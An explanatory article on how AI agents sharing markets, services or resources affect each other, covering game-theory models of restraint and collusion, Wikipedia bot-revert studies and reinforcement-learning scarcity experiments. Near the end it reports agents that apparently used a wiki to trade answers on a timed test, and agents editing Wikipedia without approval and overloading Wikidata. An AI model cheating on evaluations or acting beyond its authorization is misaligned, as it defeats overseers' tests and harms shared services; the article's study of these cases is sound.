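# Cooperation and conflict among AI agents that share markets or resources without trading

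## How agents that never trade can still affect each other

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind modern chatbots) makes the decisions. Agents can help or harm each other even when they exchange nothing. For example, two shops' pricing programs may compete for the same customers, several programs may draw on one allowance, or two programs may edit the same file. This is called interdependence, which means that one agent's result depends on what another does, whether or not they deal with each other. Researchers in economics, game theory and computer science study its effect on how often agents block, attack, tolerate or accommodate each other.

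A failure at GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, illustrates how programs can affect each other without trading. On 17 August 2026, traffic to the platform reached a new peak. According to GitHub's availability report for that month (GitHub, 2026), the load balancers in one data centre, which spread incoming requests over many machines, exceeded their limits. A component that should have scaled up did not, requests backed up, and logins began to fail across many services. The incident lasted seven hours and 35 minutes. About an hour in, some 20% of web requests and half of archive downloads returned errors, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* explains that client programs that met errors retried in a loop, which added to the traffic during the recovery.

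It is uncertain how much of this AI agents caused. GitHub pointed to growth in monthly commits (saved sets of changes to code), which had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* tied the outage to code written by AI. Later figures make the connection plausible, though they don't show the agents' share of traffic on the day of the outage. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that the platform took in 7.4 billion commits in September, and that agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project), up from 17% in March. Still, a developer whose agent submitted code that afternoon had no conflict with the people who could not log in, and probably never knew they existed.

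### Four links

The most familiar way that agents affect each other without trading is by competing for customers. When one seller's program cuts its price, some of the other seller's customers leave and its sales fall, even if the two programs never exchange messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2011 case in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Presumably neither seller gained from this, so a high price is not always a sign that sellers are cooperating.

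Agents may also draw on a common-pool resource, one where it is hard to exclude users and each unit taken leaves less for the rest. Fisheries and pastures are the standard examples. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, gives a digital example. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits for calling an outside software service, and the pool refills once a day. Each agent does its own task better by calling the service freely, but together they use up the credits well before the refill. Every task then stalls, including those of agents that used little.

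The third way agents can affect each other without trading is through side effects on a shared environment. Economists call these side effects externalities, meaning effects on others that an agent neither pays for nor gets paid for. *Artificial Id* (2026) lists shared files, code, databases and queues as places where one agent's behaviour becomes part of another's surroundings. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that a single push (sending in new code) on GitHub can set off thousands of further reads by the systems that test and scan the code. If those reads slow the service, everyone else using it has to wait. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) counts the carbon footprint of running agents among their externalities, along with more local consequences of what they do for their users. Externalities can also be good, as when an agent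 fixes a fault in a widely used software library and helps thousands of projects whose owners pay nothing for the fix.

Agents' behaviour is correlated when they make similar choices at the same time because they share a model, data or reasoning. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models with similar faults and biases. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which many people leave their shopping to agents. When one energy retailer cuts its price slightly, a large population of agents switches to it at once. The retailer raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all move to the next cheapest. No one has yet reported such a market. Correlation alone harms nobody. For example, a million agents that all choose the same font have no effect on each other. Correlation matters when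 combined with one of the other links, especially where capacity is limited. A binomial calculation of the chance that requests exceed capacity treats them as independent, so it fails when they are correlated.

Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate coupling" for the indirect linking of agents through a shared environment. They point out that agents can be coupled this way without knowing about the link or about one another.

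### Overuse, overload, dispute, restraint and collusion

The shared pool of credits can go wrong in ways that look alike from outside but have little in common. Overuse means taking more than a resource can renew, without any act aimed at another agent, as when the agents spend the day's credits by noon. Overload is a moment when requests exceed the capacity of a shared service. This can happen with plenty of credits left, if all the agents call the service in the same second and it cannot answer. A dispute, as used here, is any act or series of acts by which one agent blocks, undoes or damages another's work or access, for example by cancelling its jobs, revoking its access or undoing its changes.

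Overuse and overload can do more damage than a dispute, and people easily mistake them for hostility. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to guarantee their own users a table. The restaurants' systems overbook in reply, and pricing programs respond to partly fake demand. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Every system meets its own objective and none has attacked another, so a count of hostile acts would miss the harm. The story is an illustration, and it isn't evidence of how often such evenings will occur.

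The opposite mistake is to infer cooperation from a low number of disputes. Agents with nothing at stake between them also have no disputes, and agents can deplete a shared resource without a dispute. Cooperation here involves restraint, where an agent takes less than would serve it best in the short run and the group benefits. Restraint can come from an agreement or from tacit coordination, in which agents' behaviour settles into a jointly profitable pattern without any message or agreement.

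Among sellers, the same pattern is called collusion, which is cooperation that keeps prices above the competitive level at the buyers' expense. Collusion can be explicit, where the sellers communicate, or tacit, where they don't. Hammond and colleagues argue that the old definitions fit programs badly because it is hard to ascribe an intention to collude to a simple trading algorithm. The organisation that runs the agents also has little reason to look for collusion because, as Reid and colleagues observe, collusion usually makes it money, whereas most agent failures hurt it.

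### How often is often?

A claim that agents fight more under some condition needs a count of fights and a unit to divide it by. In many experiments the obvious unit is the episode, one complete run from its starting state, but it is not always the right one.

Suppose that in 100 episodes with plentiful supplies, two agents come within reach of each other 200 times, and one blocks the other 20 times. The experimenter then halves the supplies and runs another 100 episodes. The agents are now searching the same few places, so they meet 800 times, and one blocks the other 40 times. The number of blocks per episode has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, but the share of encounters that lead to a block has fallen from 10% to 5%. If the second set of episodes also ran twice as long, the number of blocks per hour has not changed. Someone who has to pay for the damage in each episode will care about the number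 of blocks per episode. The rate per encounter is a better guide to whether scarcity makes an agent more inclined to block another when it has the chance, and in this invented case the answer would be no.

Growth in activity causes the same problem outside the laboratory. Commits on GitHub rose more than fivefold between April and September 2026. If the chance that a commit collides with someone else's work had stayed the same, collisions would also have risen more than fivefold, without any agent changing its behavior. Real logs are also hard to interpret because an act that undoes another agent's work may be conflict or routine maintenance.

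### A worked example

A small piece of arithmetic makes it possible to say what "a stronger link" means. Two agents each decide how much to do, x1 for agent 1 and x2 for agent 2. Agent 1 earns

x1(12 − x1 − c·x2)

and agent 2 earns the same with the numbers swapped. The bracket is the return on each unit of activity, and it falls as the agents do more. The number c is the strength of the link between them.

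When c = 0, neither agent's choice affects what the other earns. Agent 1 earns x1(12 − x1), which reaches its maximum of 36 points at x1 = 6. The same is true for agent 2, so neither could gain by blocking the other or by holding back.

With c = 1, each agent's activity lowers the other's return as much as its own. Agent 1's best reply to any x2 is (12 − x2)/2, and agent 2's best reply to x1 follows the same rule. Both agents make their best reply only when each chooses 4, since (12 − 4)/2 = 4. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, and each agent earns 4 × (12 − 4 − 4) = 16. Their joint earnings depend only on their total activity and are greatest when that total is 6. If each chose 3, both would earn more, 3 × (12 − 3 − 3) = 18.

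| Agent 1 chooses | Agent 2 chooses | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

If the other agent takes 3, an agent earns 20 by taking 4 and 18 by taking 3. If the other agent takes 4, it earns 16 by taking 4 and 15 by taking 3. Each agent therefore does better by taking 4 whatever the other does, but when both take 4, each earns 16 instead of the 18 it would earn if both took 3. A situation like this, where each agent gains by taking more but all do worse when all take more, is called a social dilemma.

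Agents gain less from restraint when the link between them is weaker. With c = 0.5, the equilibrium is 4.8 each, which gives each agent about 23 points, and the joint best is 4 each, which gives each agent 24. Restraint therefore gains each agent about one point, compared with two at full strength and none when c = 0.

The formula does not include attacks, but it can be used to calculate what one would be worth. If agent 1 could shut agent 2 out altogether, it would choose 6 and earn 36, as if it were alone. That is 20 points more than at equilibrium when c = 1, about 13 more when c = 0.5, and no more when c = 0. A stronger link therefore raises the value of both restraint and blocking, but in this example it raises the value of blocking much more. Whether the agents choose restraint or blocking depends on factors outside the formula, such as the resources needed to block and whether the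 victim can retaliate, so we should not expect a simple rule that more interdependence brings more peace or more conflict.

### When the same agents meet again

In a single round, agents that care only about their own points will not both keep to 3. Repetition can change this. Suppose they play round after round, and each chooses 3 until either agent chooses something else, then chooses 4 forever. Let w be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. A low w may mean impatience, or a high chance that there will be no next round.

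An agent that breaks the pattern by taking 4 earns 20 now instead of 18, a gain of 2. From the next round on it earns 16 instead of 18, a loss of 2 in every round. The breach does not pay if

18 ≥ 20(1 − w) + 16w

which gives w ≥ (20 − 18)/(20 − 16) = 0.5. Restraint holds if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. If w is just the chance of another round, 0.5 means an expected length of two rounds, which is not demanding. The threat is credible as well, because 4 each is the Nash equilibrium, and an agent that expects 4 from the other can do no better than choose 4 itself.

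The figure of 0.5 holds if a cheat takes 4. An agent that can choose fractions would take 4.5 against 3 and earn 20.25, which raises the required weight to about 0.53. Speed of detection matters far more. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the cheat gains 2 points twice before the punishment starts, and w must be at least 0.71. If it stays hidden for good, no weight is enough. Cooperation also fails if the agents know which round is the last. No agent has a reason to hold back in that round, so none has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

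In this model, a stronger link raises the stakes but, surprisingly, barely changes how patient agents must be to maintain restraint. With fractional choices, the weight they must place on the future is about 0.51 when the link strength c is 0.5, and 0.53 when c is 1.

A high w does not guarantee any particular outcome, because choosing 4 in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the agents are. This problem is central to the argument of Trivedi and colleagues. They argue that several stable patterns are usually possible, some far better than others, and they call the process by which a society selects among them cooperation. Testing one agent against a fixed benchmark cannot reveal which pattern a group of agents will fall into, because the benchmark does not respond to what the agent does.

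Agents that are copies of one another might reach 3 each without any repetition. Hammond and colleagues describe the reasoning, which goes back to Douglas Hofstadter and others. If the other agent is sufficiently like me, it will probably choose whatever I choose, so I should compare 18 for both with 16 for both. The objection is that my choice does not cause the other agent's, and if its choice is held fixed, 4 still earns more than 3. Philosophers have not settled the question. Correlated behaviour makes overload worse, but it could also make restraint easier.

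### Two sellers, or two users of a resource

Suppose the points are profits, x1 and x2 are the quantities that two sellers of the same product bring to market, and the bracket is the price minus the cost of a unit. When the sellers collude by moving from 4 units each to 3, the total on sale falls from 8 to 6 and the margin rises from 4 to 6. The sellers gain 4 points between them. The buyers get less and pay more per unit, and their benefit, usually measured as what they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, falls by 14 points, from 32 to 18.

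Now let x1 and x2 be the number of boats that two owners send to a fishing ground, and let the bracket be the catch per boat after costs. If each owner sends 3 boats instead of 4, the total again falls from 8 to 6, and each boat brings in 6 instead of 4. Together the owners gain the same 4 points, the fish are under less pressure, and no third party is worse off, unless the smaller total catch raises the price of fish. In that case buyers pay more, and the situation partly resembles the one with the sellers.

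The equations, the equilibrium, the temptation to cheat and the weight of 0.5 are all identical. A training method or an instruction that makes agents better at restraint can therefore be good or bad, depending on who outside the game is affected.

### Names for the failures

The most widely used classification of multi-agent failures, by Hammond and colleagues, sorts them by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure between agents that have the same objective. To demonstrate it, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the American rule of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian rule of yielding to the left. Both copies had the same objective, to let the ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

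In their scheme, conflict is failure between agents whose objectives differ but overlap. They define it very broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. The equilibrium of 4 each in the fishing ground is conflict by this definition, and so is the exhaustion of a shared resource. This is much broader than a dispute, so a study that follows their usage may report a high rate of "conflict" without any disputes. They also use "collusion" broadly, to mean any unwanted cooperation, which includes agents that jointly get round a safety check as well as sellers that keep prices up.

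They expect miscoordination to fade as agents become more capable, since better communication and better models of others help agents that want the same thing. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' incentives, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively. Trivedi and colleagues say much the same about shared resources. This argument is structural, and it could turn out wrong if more capable agents are also better at the sort of calculation in which w appears.

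Reid and colleagues classify situations by who is in a position to act. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or there may be no common authority. In the second case they describe "shared resource management failure", in which several agents together degrade a resource they all use, although each is rationally pursuing the objective of its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). They regard language-model agents as especially prone to this failure. An agent may overlook sustainability unless its instructions mention it, and even then it may balance its current task against future supply differently than its principal intended.

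They also hold that voluntary restraint does not work, because organisations whose agents hold back soon extract less than those whose agents do not. In the table above, the user who holds back gets 15 points while the other gets 20. This seems too strong as a general claim, since two agents that meet repeatedly, see each other's use and can answer a breach have enough reason to hold back without enforcement. The claim is much more convincing for large and changing populations, where a newcomer can take 4 and leave before anyone reacts. For such cases, Reid and colleagues want the shared infrastructure to ration use through prices or quotas and to slow all agents down automatically when total use passes a threshold. They draw on older research on commons that people managed successfully with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences. In the worked example,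 an enforced quota of 3 gives both users 18 points at any value of w, even zero.

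## Counting disputes between Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia keeps a public history of the changes to each page. Many of these changes come from bots, which are scripts that volunteers write and run for repetitive work such as undoing vandalism, checking spelling and updating links. The bots in the two main studies of the subject date from 2001 to 2016 and follow fixed rules. A typical bot looks for pages that match a pattern and changes the text, regardless of who wrote it. Two bots that edit the same page are connected only through that page, and their owners may never have had any contact.

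A revert is an edit that undoes someone else's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. If one bot changes a page from A to B and a second bot changes it back to A, the second bot has reverted the first. Researchers can find reverts without reading the text by computing a hash (a short code derived from the full text) of the page after each edit and looking for hashes that recur. This method works in any language and on millions of pages, which makes reverts a convenient measure of disputes.

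### The first count

In *Even good bots fight* (2017, preprint 2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia, from its launch in January 2001 to 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. To find the bots, they collected 6,627 accounts that had some spelling of "bot" in their names or were on a list of active bots. They then checked the accounts' user pages and kept 1,549 as bots. They treated bots with the same owner as one bot and ignored reverts between a bot and its owner.

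In the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, while human editors reverted other humans an average of three times each. Bots averaged 24 such reverts each in the German edition and 185 in the Portuguese. The Guardian, in an article reprinted by Columbia Engineering, described years of combat between bots and reported that the German edition had the fewest fights.

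These averages divide the reverts by the number of bots, and a bot makes far more edits than a person. Tsvetkova and colleagues warned that the higher number does not mean that bots fight more than humans. Their supplementary data also give reverts per edit. The table shows bots reverting bots and humans reverting humans.

| Edition | Reverts per bot | Reverts per human | Reverts per bot edit | Reverts per human edit |
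|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 3.1 | 0.002 | 0.079 |
| German | 24 | 2.2 | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 2.3 | 0.006 | 0.066 |

Per edit, bots on English Wikipedia reverted each other about one-fortieth as often as humans did. Counting per edit also changes the ranking of the language editions. German bots had the fewest reverts per bot, but they reverted each other about twice as often per edit as English bots.

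Two other findings seemed to point to lasting disputes. The typical gap between successive reverts by a pair of bots was about a month, whereas human pairs had typical gaps of two minutes, 24 hours or a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested this was because bots work through articles systematically and Wikipedia usually requires them to wait ten seconds between edits. At that rate a bot can make about 260,000 edits in 30 days, so a busy bot could plausibly take a month to return to a page. Bots also returned reverts more often. In the English edition, 46% of the bot pairs with any reverts between them had at least one returned revert, compared with 9% of human pairs. The researchers concluded that sterile fights between bots could continue for years, and thought the likely cause was that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

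### Sorting the reverts

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the count in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and came to a very different conclusion. Both were long-standing Wikipedia editors who had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site. Their data covered seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and included 561,936 reverts between bots in encyclopedia articles.

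The first measure was timing, because a bot that reverts another's edit within five minutes is more likely to be in a dispute with it than one that does so five years later. The median delay before a revert was 62 days across all seven editions and 138 days in English. The second measure was whether the reverted bot ever responded on the same page. In 93.9% of cases it did not, and only 1.5% of the reverts belonged to a series of more than two between the same bots on one article.

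This does not contradict the finding that 46% of pairs had a returned revert, because the two studies count reverts differently. If bot A reverts bot B on a page about Japan, and B reverts A on a page about Estonia, Tsvetkova and colleagues count a pair with a returned revert, while Geiger and Halfaker count two unanswered reverts. Geiger and Halfaker's count is the better guide to whether two bots are stuck in a loop, since a loop requires both to keep changing the same text.

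The timing and repetition of reverts don't show what a bot was doing, so Geiger and Halfaker read individual cases. They chose cases from the extremes and the middle of both distributions, and for each one read the page history, the owner's application to run the bot and the discussions among editors. From these cases they listed recognisable kinds of bot work. They then classified the whole dataset using edit summaries, the short notes that English Wikipedia requires bots to leave with their edits. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to match the notes to kinds of work, checked random samples of the matches, and repeated the process until few reverts remained unclassified.

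Repairing redirects (pages that send the reader to another title) and maintaining links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. About 3.5% were known bot fights, had the word "revert" in the summary, or fitted no pattern. Geiger and Halfaker's most conservative estimate is therefore that conflict made up no more than 4% of the reverts. Only 3,007 reverts in the 3.5% group, or about 0.5% of all reverts in articles, came within 180 days and belonged to a repeated exchange on the same page.

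These estimates depend heavily on the edit summaries. Timing and repetition alone would have left about 30,600 suspicious reverts, or 5.5% of the total, and Geiger and Halfaker used the summaries to rule out nine-tenths of those. A summary records what the owner programmed the bot to report, which may differ from what the bot did. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that their patterns may have matched some reverts wrongly, so 4% is not a strict upper limit. But they checked samples of every type and published them with their code, and the errors would have to be enormous for conflict to explain most of the reverts.

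### Xqbot and DarknessBot

The Guardian reported that one of the most intense battles was between Xqbot and DarknessBot, which clashed over 3,629 articles between 2009 and 2010. Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits, and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's. Geiger and Halfaker traced what happened on one of these pages.

In July 2008 an editor renamed the article "Japan-United States relations", replacing the hyphen with a longer dash. The original title became a redirect to the new one. In February 2009 a second editor put spaces around the dash, which changed the title again. The original title now led to another redirect. Wikipedians call this a double redirect and want bots to remove it. Less than five hours later, Xqbot pointed the original title straight to the latest one.

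In September 2009 a third editor took the spaces out again, creating another double redirect. DarknessBot repaired it in the same way, by pointing the old page to the current title. That title was the one from July 2008, so the old page's text was the same as before Xqbot's edit. By the usual definition, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. Within minutes it made 24 more such reverts on the other redirects to the same article.

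Both bots ran the same publicly available code. If Xqbot had done the work in September, it would have made the same edit and reverted itself. Bots often revert themselves. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student project by Newcomb and Mangane, found that every revert of AvicBot's edits in its sample was made by AvicBot itself, because the bot maintains lists and kept updating them. If there was any disagreement about Japan and the United States, it was between people, and they may only have been following a style guide that changed.

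### AnomieBOT and CyberBot II

In July 2016 two bots came into real conflict. CyberBot II was meant to find references with dead links and add a link to a saved copy in the Internet Archive. A bug made it delete part of the reference instead, though its edit summaries still described this as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the missing part, and CyberBot II then found the dead link again and deleted the same text. This produced 41 reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Across 15 pages, the two bots reverted each other 396 times.

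Stopping either AnomieBOT or CyberBot II would have ended their cycle, whereas if DarknessBot had stopped, the next bot would have made its repairs. This difference helps distinguish a dispute from shared maintenance, but a revert count doesn't show it. The owners of AnomieBOT and CyberBot II agreed on what both bots should do.

Bots with opposed rules can produce the same loop even when neither has a bug. Mathbot maintained index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and wrote its links in a form that gave the page title twice. FrescoBot, whose job included shortening such links, did so every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012. It did little harm, since both forms of the link lead to the same page.

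### The peak of 2013

Routine work also explains why reverts between bots rose sharply and then fell. Each article used to carry its own list of links to the same subject in other languages. Whenever an editor renamed an article, bots had to correct the lists in every other edition. In 2013 Wikipedia's editions moved these links to Wikidata, a central database, and a bot called Addbot removed the redundant lists. Between 5 and 25 March it undid 146,614 contributions by other bots across all types of page in the English edition. Addbot's owner had applied for permission in advance, and the work went ahead without major objections, but a simple count of reverts would make it the worst attack by one bot on others in Wikipedia's history.

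In English articles, reverts between bots rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016, so the decline mainly reversed the earlier rise. In the Chinese edition, they fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. The median delay before a revert in English grew from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Geiger and Halfaker think this may reflect both the removal of old links and fewer real conflicts as bot policies became stronger. Tsvetkova and colleagues had already written that their results were largely due to bots that maintained links, and that they believed the conflict they had observed no longer occurred.

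### Approval and human maintainers

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot in the English edition must be harmless and useful, use its own account, and be approved for a specific task before it edits articles. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, has reviewed applications in some form since 2004. Any editor can raise a problem with a bot's owner, who must respond or risk losing the approval, and any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot immediately. Several other editions have similar rules. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore went too far in suggesting that owners had no formal mechanism for coordination.

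Approval did not prevent every dispute. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II were both approved, and the bug broke a task that the committee had good reason to accept. No prior review of either bot could have caught the cause of another dispute, in which an administrator told Cydebot to move pages to a renamed category but forgot to update the setting that RussBot relied on. RussBot moved the pages back, and Cydebot moved them again.

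People ended these disputes once they noticed them. After several editors complained about CyberBot II, its owner disabled it, fixed the bug and restarted it. RussBot's owner spotted the category problem and removed the outdated setting. Mathbot's link format went unnoticed for more than two years, and its owner changed it once someone raised it. A separate argument over which pages Mathbot should link to was a real disagreement between people, and took two months and 17,500 words to settle. Under the settlement, Mathbot's main lists would follow the general rules, and the mathematics editors would keep their own lists elsewhere on the site.

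Wikipedians had already identified and resolved every bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is good evidence that complaints and repairs worked, but it doesn't show how many disputes were prevented by requiring approval for bots, because neither study compared Wikipedia with a similar site that let bots edit without approval.

Newcomb and Mangane looked at four bots in the first three weeks of January 2019 and found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. Their samples were small, and they counted only reverts within 24 hours, so they would have missed half of the slow exchange between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

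### Language-model agents on wikis

These studies are dated and concern simple scripts. Recent reports about language-model agents on wikis count edits or requests, but not how often one agent undid another's work. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* reports that researchers found 15,000 to 18,000 edits on a little-used German site by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the agents used the site as a message board to trade answers on a timed test, which is closer to cooperation than to a dispute.

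On Wikipedia itself, AI agents' known clashes have been with people. The agent TomWikiAssist wrote articles on subjects it chose itself, and in March 2026 an administrator blocked it because it had no bot approval. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent admitted it had not applied for approval and called this a plausible reading of the rules.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits, which it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. If so, that was overload rather than a dispute. The foundation also complained about the effort needed to identify whose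 agents they were. Wikipedia relies on a bot's named owner to answer complaints and end disputes, and these agents had no declared owner.

Geiger and Halfaker's method would probably be harder to apply to such agents, since a language model can word each edit summary differently. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, links to the foundation's public list of the edits, so researchers could at least look for reverts among them. They would have to interpret any reverts carefully, because almost all the edits were in sandboxes, test areas that Wikipedia's own bots routinely clear.

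## Scarcity and aggression among learning agents

Wikipedia's bots followed rules that their owners wrote, and they had nothing to gain from a dispute. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to study what agents do when they can gain from fighting. Nobody programs these agents to attack or to keep the peace. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have led to more reward in the long run. When several agents learn in the same world, each treats the others as part of its surroundings.

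### Gathering

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced Gathering, a game in which two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple earns one point and grows back after a set number of time steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself while the other agent is away.

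The researchers controlled scarcity by varying how long apples took to grow back. They also varied how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit, and called this setting "conflict cost", although a longer removal harms the victim and benefits the attacker. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each environment and measured aggression as the number of times the agents fired, divided by the time both were in the game.

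Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the other agent for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents did not learn to attack, because removing a rival would have gained them nothing.

This is good evidence that scarcity can produce aggression without anyone instructing the agents to be aggressive. It is weaker evidence about how agents behave in each encounter, because the measure counts shots per unit of time, and two agents waiting for the same few apples probably meet more often. They also have time to spare, so they lose less by shooting.

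Patience supported restraint in the repeated game described earlier, but in Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive. Patience makes actions with delayed benefits more attractive, and attacking in Gathering takes time and brings extra apples only afterwards.

### Larger networks and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues also changed the size of the neural network that each agent used to choose its actions. In Gathering, agents with larger networks fired more. The researchers also tested this in Wolfpack, a game in which two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are close. A wolf can hunt alone, or it can cooperate by hunting with the other or waiting for it before the capture. Larger networks led to more cooperation in Wolfpack.

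A larger network helps agents learn the harder skill in each game, which is attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack. Collecting apples in Gathering requires almost no attention to the other agent, whereas hitting a moving rival requires aim. In Wolfpack, chasing the prey alone is easy, but reaching it together is difficult.

When the researchers matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones, and lone hunters against cooperative ones, the payoffs in both games had the same structure as the social dilemma in the worked example. A table of payoffs would therefore not have revealed the opposite effects of network size. Those effects fit Hammond and colleagues' expectation that more capable agents will coordinate better but won't necessarily fight less. However, the networks were tiny, with 32 units in each of two hidden layers by default, so the result cannot be extended to large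 language models without new evidence.

### A resource that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back, however many the agents collect. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four are nearby. The chance is 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the end of the episode. As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps.

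No single score describes how well such a group is doing, so the researchers defined four measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The total reward of all agents, divided by the number of time steps |
| Equality | 1 − Σ\|Ri − Rj\| / (2N ΣRi), where Ri is agent i's total reward, N is the number of agents and the first sum covers all pairs i, j |
| Sustainability | The average time step at which agents collect their rewards |
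| Peace | The average number of agents in the game, and not removed by a hit, at each step |

Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same. If two agents earn 30 and 10, equality is 0.75. Sustainability is low when agents collect everything early and find nothing later.

The peace measure depends on how much time agents lose to attacks, not on how many attacks they attempt, so a beam that misses leaves it unchanged. Suppose 12 agents play for 1,000 steps and score 40 hits. If each hit removes the victim for 25 steps, the agents lose 1,000 steps between them, and peace is 11 out of a possible 12. If each hit removed the victim for 50 steps, the same 40 hits would reduce peace to 10.

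The agents went through three phases of learning. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful. The agents began by moving at random, then learned to head for areas with more apples and stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. In the second phase, before they had started to fight, they became so good at harvesting that the stock collapsed. At the height of this phase, they used up all the apples about halfway through each episode. Their harvest fell to less than half of what they had collected when acting at random.

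After about 1,500 episodes, the agents learned that when apples were very scarce, hitting another agent with the beam left more for themselves. They later learned to do this when apples were more abundant too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. Agents that were hit left the game and could not harvest, so the fighting reduced the pressure on the stock of apples. In a control experiment without the beam, the agents' behaviour was much less sustainable.

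Scarcity therefore led the agents to fight, which then made apples less scarce. Someone who saw only the late episodes, when apples were plentiful and attacks were frequent, might wrongly conclude that abundance causes conflict. Fighting was also an inefficient way to protect the stock. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, but the group would have collected the most if seven agents had refrained.

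To study territory, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of 12 agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small part of the map, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The others generally depleted the area left to them. In other experiments, all the agents had the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. Inequality was greater when each region had a single entrance, because the first agent that learned to guard one could take most of the apples. When one region was richer than the others, its advantage lasted.

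### Language-model agents in similar worlds

These historical results come from agents that started with no knowledge and learned everything inside the game. Language models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing about survival, fairness and war, and researchers usually describe the rules to them in words without training them further.

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs to play Gathering with ten agents, and let each model revise its program three times. When given only the average reward, the models wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When also given the four measures above, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. Gemini's programs collected about 4.6 apples per step with either kind of feedback. However, all ten agents ran the same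 program, and the instruction was to maximise the average reward, so no agent had a rival in the usual sense. The peaceful solution therefore shows what one organisation might choose for its own agents, but not what competitors would do.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in direct competition. They based their world on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and died if it ran out. The researchers explained these rules in the prompt and told agents that they could share energy or kill nearby agents to take theirs, but did not tell them to survive.

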